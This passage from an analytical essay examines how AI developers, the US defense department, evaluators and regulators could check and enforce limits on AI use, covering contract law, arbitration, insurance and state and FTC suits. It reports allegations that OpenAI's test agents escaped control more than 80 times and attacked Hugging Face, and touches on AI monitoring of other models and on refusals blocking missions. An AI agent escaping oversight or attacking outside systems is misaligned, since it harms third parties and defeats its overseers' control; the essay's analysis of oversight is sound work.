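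Meanwhile the department can keep Anthropic out of its contracts, and the California injunction lets civilian agencies use Claude. Vincent (2026) reports in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that the department was preparing to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic by that month. Even a fast-tracked replacement with the whole government's backing would take around seven months.

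### How could either side check the limits?

The department's supporters argue that elected officials and the law should decide how the military uses its tools. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, said in a post that the military needs full access to any model in its sensitive systems (quoted in MeriTalk). Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, objects to the uncertainty created when a supplier of critical technology reserves control over lawful uses. The D.C. Circuit accepted that a refusal during fighting could cost lives. Michael argued on more commercial grounds, on CNBC in November, that a supplier whose terms rule out weapons development is of little use to companies that develop weapons (quoted in Freedom Bunker, *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026).

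Amodei told the department that Anthropic's model, Claude, was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given the possible consequences of a mistake, and that surveillance law predates what AI can do with data about Americans. He also said Anthropic had never tried to restrict its technology case by case. On this view, a developer is entitled to refuse uses its product isn't ready for, and a customer who disagrees can buy elsewhere. Lin noted that nobody disputed the department's freedom to choose another supplier.

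The two sides were partly arguing about different limits, contractual bans and trained refusals. Claude Gov would keep working if the department broke a contractual ban, so the ban can't stop a mission. A trained refusal can, and the commercial model's behaviour shows that this concern is reasonable. The department can test for refusals, as it did before approving each version, and it can keep an approved version unchanged. Testing is less effective against rare or deliberately hidden behaviour, but that is true of every developer's models, as the department conceded in California.

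Anthropic had far less ability to check, because it could not see prompts or risk scores and could only ask people. When one of its executives questioned a military software vendor about the use of Claude in an operation, the department cited this as a reason for distrust, although Amodei had told the department that Anthropic had no objection to the use. Anthropic also offered to consider exceptions to its bans, which it may have seen as flexibility. Michael said the department would have had to telephone for permission in real time, and he described this as giving Anthropic an approval role in military operations.

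A developer that wants enforceable limits could keep the model on servers it can access. When OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department in February, it said it would supply models only through the cloud and keep running its own safety systems. Amodei dismissed the agreed safeguards as "safety theater" in a leaked memo to his staff. In a July statement, described in Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI maintained that its contracts rule out mass domestic surveillance and directing autonomous weapons. These limits are close to the terms the department refused from Anthropic. The outcomes may have differed because of the exact wording or because of the companies' relations with the government, and the public accounts don't settle which.

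Supplying the model through the cloud lets OpenAI monitor its use and cut off access, but it also creates the dependence that the department said it feared from Anthropic. If the customer insists on an isolated system, a cleared inspector whom both sides accept could read the stored risk scores, sample the prompts behind them, and tell the developer only whether the limits had held. This would need little new technology, because Claude Gov already records the scores. Judging the prompts would be harder. A request to analyze phone records may not show whether the people are Americans or whether a court approved the search, so the inspector would also need access to the surrounding files.

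## What can each side do if the other breaks the bargain?

When an inspector finds that a customer has broken an agreed limit, the developer has evidence but not a remedy. An evaluator whose access ends early is in a similar position. Their options depend first on whether the other side made a binding promise.

### Is there a binding promise?

US courts generally enforce a promise if the other side gave something in exchange for it, which lawyers call consideration. Consideration doesn't have to be money. If a developer promises 20 days of access and an evaluator promises to run tests, keep secrets and deliver a report, each side's promises are consideration for the other's. METR's refusal to take fees therefore doesn't make its agreements unenforceable.

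Vague wording is a bigger risk because a developer that offers access "as it considers appropriate" hasn't really promised any, and can withhold it without breaching the agreement. The evaluator may still have to keep what it did see secret, so an agreement that looks mutual can bind only the evaluator. Courts sometimes enforce a promise made without consideration if someone reasonably relied on it, but they may award only the losses from relying on it.

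Agreements with government institutes are harder to classify. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) quotes a spokesperson who said CAISI's partnerships with OpenAI and Anthropic "reflect updated MOUs" (memoranda of understanding). NIST, CAISI's parent body, calls its newer arrangements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI "agreements". Neither label determines whether an agreement is binding. A court would ask whether both sides meant to be bound, the terms were definite, and the signing official had authority to commit the government.

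A cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA), which US law lets federal laboratories sign with outside partners, would give a developer a stronger legal position. Under the definition reprinted by CustomsMobile, the government can contribute staff, services and facilities "but not funds to non-Federal parties". According to PolicyRisk's summary of the statute, the laboratory must not disclose trade secrets it obtains from a partner. In *Spectrum Sciences & Software v. United States* (2008), the Court of Federal Claims found that the Air Force had breached a CRADA by releasing a company's proprietary data. That court mostly awards money and generally can't order the government to carry out an agreement. It is unclear whether CAISI's agreements with developers are CRADAs, because the texts aren't public.

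Public pledges are the weakest of these promises in contract law. When Altman promised "employee-like access" in September, no evaluator had given OpenAI anything in return. An evaluator that hired staff because of the pledge could argue reliance, but would have to persuade a court that such a general statement was definite enough to plan around. The White House Accord is also a voluntary pledge. Such pledges matter more to regulators, who can treat them as statements to the public.

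### What could a court award?

Damages for breach normally put the injured party where it would have been if the other side had performed. This works for a customer who paid for computing capacity and had to rent it elsewhere at a higher price, but it works badly for an unpaid evaluator.

Suppose an evaluator spends $30,000 preparing tests and assigns four people, at $1,000 a day each, to a 20-day window. The developer cuts off access after six days, when the evaluator has spent $54,000 on a test that would have earned it nothing even if completed. Under section 349 of the Restatement, a court can award wasted spending minus any loss the injured party would have suffered anyway. The developer could argue that the evaluator would have lost the whole $54,000, and more, if the test had gone ahead. The award might then be a token sum, and it wouldn't cover the public's loss from an untested model.

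The parties can avoid this by agreeing on a sum in advance. US courts enforce agreed damages if the amount is reasonable given the expected or actual loss and the difficulty of proving it, but not if it is a penalty, so a forfeit large enough to deter cheating may be unenforceable. In the earlier example, a customer who catches a worthless substitute only 30% of the time needs a forfeit of 200 to deter a developer from saving 60 by cheating. The customer's own loss is only 150, so a court might strike out the clause. If the customer could catch 40% of substitutes, a forfeit of 150 would be enough, and it would match the loss. Better checking therefore reduces the forfeit needed and makes the clause easier to defend. English courts are more flexible, since they ask whether the sum is out of all proportion to a legitimate interest in performance.

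A court can also order a party to perform when money is an inadequate remedy, as it is for a lost evaluation. But judges dislike orders they would have to supervise. A judge could enforce an order to "restore API access to this checkpoint for 14 business days." An order to "cooperate fully with the evaluator" would invite repeated disputes over what it requires. Even a precise order may come after the developer has released the model. The evaluator could ask the court to delay the release, but it would have little basis for doing so unless the developer had promised to wait.

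### Acting without a judge

Most parties start with steps they can take themselves. A customer can withhold payment, a developer can close an API, and an evaluator can stop work. But a party that stops performing over a trivial breach may be in breach itself. Contracts usually require written notice and time to fix the problem before termination, and allow immediate suspension only in emergencies such as a leak or an escaped agent.

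A suspension of access can use up most of a testing window even if neither side formally ends the agreement. A simple clause would pause the window until access returns.

An evaluator's fastest remedy is to tell the public. Apollo and Transluce may explain how OpenAI's limits affected their work. An agreement could go further and let the evaluator publish a fixed statement without approval, such as "the developer ended access after six of the 20 agreed days". The statement would reveal no secrets, and both sides would know its contents in advance. Evaluators can also speak about the industry in general. METR has told Congress that many frontier companies rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor the models they test, according to CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026).

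Public notice works only if readers care, and one more complaint may do little harm to a developer that already has a bad reputation. The notice also has to be accurate, because an evaluator that blames the developer for the evaluator's own delay would damage the reputation its reports depend on.

### Experts and arbitrators

Parties that want a faster decision than a court can give often choose a private decision-maker. In expert determination, a specialist answers a defined question, and the contract makes the answer binding. This suits questions that both sides agree how to answer, such as whether two hashes match or how many hours a cluster ran.

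An expert bound to secrecy could also settle disputes over redaction. Suppose a developer may remove only details of model architecture, but it strikes out a paragraph about how staff responded to warnings from a monitoring system. The expert could read the paragraph and decide within five business days whether the developer was allowed to remove it. The evaluator could challenge the redaction without making the text public.

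The expert can't make up for a vague question, such as whether a model has reached AGI. A mistaken answer is hard to overturn unless the expert acted dishonestly or answered the wrong question. If the losing side ignores the decision, the winner has to sue for breach of contract.

Arbitration is closer to a private trial. The arbitrator can hear the whole dispute and award damages, and courts in more than 170 countries enforce arbitral awards under the New York Convention, which gives them few grounds to refuse. International Chamber of Commerce rules normally require an emergency arbitrator to decide within 15 days of receiving the file. A 20-business-day testing window lasts about 28 calendar days, so even an emergency order could arrive after half the window has passed.

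Arbitration is usually private. Developers like this because it protects their secrets, but it could also hide that a developer keeps breaking its agreements with evaluators. A contract can let the evaluator publish the outcome while keeping the evidence confidential. A nonprofit evaluator might be unable to pay for the hearing, so the developer could agree to pay the arbitrator whoever wins. An arbitration clause doesn't bind a regulator, who never signed it.

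### When the developer is the injured party

Developers mostly fear leaks. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act lets the owner of a secret seek an injunction and damages covering its actual losses and the other side's unjust gains. If the misuse was wilful and malicious, a court can add up to twice those damages. In extraordinary cases, it can order marshals to seize material without warning the other side. The owner must show that it took reasonable measures to protect the secret, which is one reason developers insist on non-disclosure agreements and controlled devices.

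An injunction is most useful before publication, because a judge can stop an evaluator from posting a training method but can't keep rivals from knowing it once it's posted. Damages wouldn't make up for the leak, because a nonprofit evaluator that caused a $50 million loss couldn't pay for it. The developers' worry about embedded staff is therefore reasonable, and it explains why they rely on escorts, narrow access and the threat of exclusion more than on lawsuits.

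These powers can also frighten an honest evaluator. Many US states have laws against suits meant to silence speech on public issues. In California, a defendant can ask the court to strike such a suit early and recover legal fees unless the plaintiff shows that it will probably win. But an evaluator that validly agreed to keep information secret has largely given up this protection for that information. A well-drafted agreement would therefore list what is secret, avoid any ban on criticism, and require the developer to use expert determination before it sues over a report. Federal law protects individuals who disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer in order to report a suspected crime.

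### Researchers without an agreement

Many people test models through ordinary accounts. *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025), a policy brief from Stanford University's AI institute, HAI, finds that none of seven leading developers comprehensively protected this work. Their terms of service barred many kinds of safety research, such as bypassing ChatGPT's, Claude's or Gemini's safeguards to look for national-security threats. Researchers risked losing their accounts or being sued. Several companies had pledged at the White House in 2023 to encourage outsiders to find and report problems, but HAI judges that they followed through unevenly.

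The proposed remedy is a safe harbour, a commitment not to punish good-faith research. More than 350 researchers and advocates called for one in an open letter in March 2024. It needs to cover account closures as well as lawsuits, because a promise not to sue is of little use to a researcher who loses access. Software security offers a model. Many companies promise not to pursue people who report flaws responsibly, and the US Justice Department has a policy against prosecuting good-faith security research, though that policy doesn't stop companies from suing.

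The main objection to a safe harbour is that criminals would call themselves researchers. Developers could require researchers to register or to report promptly and privately, and could exclude anyone who steals data or attacks other people's systems. A harder problem is who decides whether someone acted in good faith. If the developer decides, the promise is weak, so an independent reviewer should hear appeals. Even a strong safe harbour gives no access to unreleased models or internal records, so it can supplement an evaluation agreement but not replace one.

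Contracted evaluators also need funding that they won't lose if their report is unfavourable. For a $400,000 fee, for example, a developer could pay $100,000 at signing and place $300,000 with a neutral party, which would pay the evaluator when it delivers a report of the agreed scope, whatever the report concludes. This protects the current fee but not next year's contract. Multi-year funding from several donors, or a pool that assigns evaluators to developers, would better protect future income, although developers could still cut their contributions to a pool they fund entirely if they all disliked the results.

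### Insurers

An insurer has its own reason to check a developer's claims because it pays if they are wrong. Suppose it covers losses of up to $10 million and has a 2% chance each year of paying the full amount, for an expected annual cost of $200,000. If a $50,000 inspection cuts that chance to 1%, the expected cost falls by $100,000, so the insurer will want the inspection even if the customer never asks for one. If the developer refuses, the insurer can charge more or withdraw cover.

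The cap limits this incentive. Suppose the same system has a small chance of causing $1 billion of harm, and another test would lower that chance by a tenth of a percentage point. The test would reduce expected harm by $1 million, but it would save the insurer only $10,000 on average because the insurer's loss is capped at $10 million. Insurers are therefore more useful as a check on frequent, moderate losses than on catastrophes.

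In January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy forms for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability cover, while specialist AI cover was growing. The German reinsurer Munich Re has insured AI performance since 2018. In 2025, the Canadian company Armilla and underwriters at Lloyd's of London began selling cover for losses from AI tools that underperform. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a US start-up, ties insurance for AI agents to audits against its own standard.

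These products mainly protect businesses that sell or use AI tools. The hospital in the earlier example might buy one to cover bad summaries, but it is not clear that any would pay an evaluator for lost access or a developer for leaked weights. A contract could still use an insurer to check on the developer by requiring the developer to keep a stated level of cover and to tell customers if the insurer cancels it. Customers have reason to ask to see the exclusions, because an insurer has no reason to inspect the main risk if the policy leaves it out.

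### Regulators and the promises companies make

Outsiders can sometimes act on a promise that no party to the contract would enforce. On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group over the July attack on Hugging Face and other incidents. He had opened a formal investigation and served a subpoena in September, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI* (2026).

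The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* brings claims against OpenAI under two laws, one against unfair or fraudulent business practices and one on public nuisance. It alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested experimental models under strict control while it missed or ignored signs that agents had escaped. It also alleges that the company broke its own internal policies, and states that OpenAI admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing. These allegations are unproven. The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) quotes OpenAI's spokesperson as replying that every major lab has identified the same challenge and that the company has published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards.

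If OpenAI told the public that it followed its internal policies, breaking one helps the state show that those statements were misleading, though it is not in itself a breach of contract with the public. Bonta could win the nuisance claim by showing that the testing endangered the public, even if OpenAI had never said anything about safety.

Bonta is seeking civil penalties and a court order requiring OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits from them. California's unfair-competition law allows up to $2,500 per violation, so the total depends on how the court counts violations. The maximum would be $200,000 if each of 80 incidents were one violation, but $2.5 billion if a misleading statement to each of a million Californian users counted separately.

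The state has also had trouble getting evidence. According to the complaint, OpenAI answered subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively. If the state's account is right, an evaluator with only a contract and no subpoena power should expect little evidence from a developer that refuses to cooperate.

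The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) confirmed on 30 September that it is looking into unfair or deceptive acts and harm to consumers, according to ABC News' *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). In October it subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic for marketing materials and documents on security incidents, safeguards and privacy policies (Engadget, *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*). The marketing and privacy documents would help it compare what the companies said with what they did.

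Zweifel-Keegan, in *A view from DC*, an opinion piece for a privacy professionals' association, thinks the FTC could enforce the White House Accord. There is a precedent in privacy. Facebook accepted an FTC order in 2012 to settle charges over broken privacy promises, and paid $5 billion in 2019 for violating that order. This kind of enforcement is slow because the FTC generally can't fine a company for a first deceptive statement, only for breaching an order or rule.

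The FTC would also have to show that the statement was likely to mislead consumers on something that mattered to them. That is easier to show for "your data is private" than for "an outside auditor will check our controls". OpenAI has slightly strengthened the case against itself by saying that its four evaluation agreements support its commitments under the Accord, as ITPro reported. If it quietly ended those assessments while still advertising them, the statement would look deceptive. Ending them openly would be harder to challenge. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, has also shown restraint. He dissented from a 2024 order against Rytr, an AI writing tool, and the commission withdrew the order in 2025.

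Zweifel-Keegan adds that the FTC's investigation covers METR as well as the developers. The FTC can therefore ask evaluators for records they hold in confidence. Evaluators' contracts should allow them to comply with a subpoena and require them to notify the developer where the law permits.

The other cases mix claims about statements with claims about conduct in different proportions.

| Case | Claims about what a company said | Claims that need no promise |
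|---|---|---|
| California against OpenAI, November 2026 | Misleading assurances about safeguards and monitoring | Public nuisance; unfair practices |
| Florida against OpenAI and Altman, June 2026 | Fraudulent misrepresentation; deceptive trade practices | Negligence, gross negligence, strict liability, public nuisance |
| Eight states against OpenAI, October 2026 | Marketing ChatGPT as safe | Design that exposed children and other vulnerable users to serious risks |
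| FTC inquiry | Possible deception | Possible unfair practices that harm consumers |
| European Commission inquiry | None reported | Possible failure to assess risks under the AI Act |
| Nonprofits against four developers, November 2026 | None reported | Inability to control the systems they are building |

Florida has sued OpenAI and its CEO, and ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO* lists the counts. The state wants up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land (2026). *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws* (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026) describes the eight states' separate suits. The European Commission had sent only requests for information when Newsit's *Η Κομισιόν βάζει στο «στόχαστρο» OpenAI και Anthropic για κυβερνοεπιθέσεις* relayed a Bloomberg report that it might open formal cases against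 OpenAI and Anthropic in December or January. The AI Act exempts some research, so the companies may dispute whether the Act covers internal testing. Public Citizen and other nonprofits have asked a court to halt further development by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and SpaceX, according to Sostav's *Власти Калифорнии подали иск против OpenAI из-за рисков для общественной безопасности*.

None of these cases involved enforcing an evaluation agreement. If a developer cut short an evaluator's access, the evaluator would still have to rely on its own contract or persuade a regulator that the developer had misled the public about the evaluation.

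The table sets out the main remedies. The times are rough and assume that the other side resists.

| Remedy | Who can use it | How fast | What they must prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspending performance | Either party | Same day | A serious breach, or an emergency the contract covers |
| Withholding payment | Customer or investor | Next payment date | That a condition of payment has not occurred |
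| Termination | Either party | Days to weeks, after notice | A serious breach that the other side did not fix |
| Public notice of refused access | Evaluator, if its confidentiality terms allow it | Same day | Nothing in advance, but the statement must be accurate |
| Expert determination | Either party, if the contract provides for it | Days to weeks | A defined technical fact |
| Arbitration | Either party, if both agreed to it | About two weeks for an emergency order; months for an award | Breach, and the loss it caused |
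| Agreed damages | The injured party | Months if disputed | Breach; the other side may argue that the sum is a penalty |
| Ordinary damages | The injured party | Often more than a year | Breach, cause and amount |
| Injunction against disclosure | Usually the developer | Days for a temporary order | A likely leak and harm that money can't repair |
| Order to perform | Usually the customer or evaluator | Weeks to months | A definite promise, and that money is inadequate |
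| Escrow release | Customer | Weeks | An agreed release event |
| Insurance claim | Policyholder | Weeks to months | A loss within the policy |
| Suit by a regulator | State attorneys general, the FTC | Months to file; often years to finish | Misleading statements, unfair conduct or, in some states, a public nuisance |
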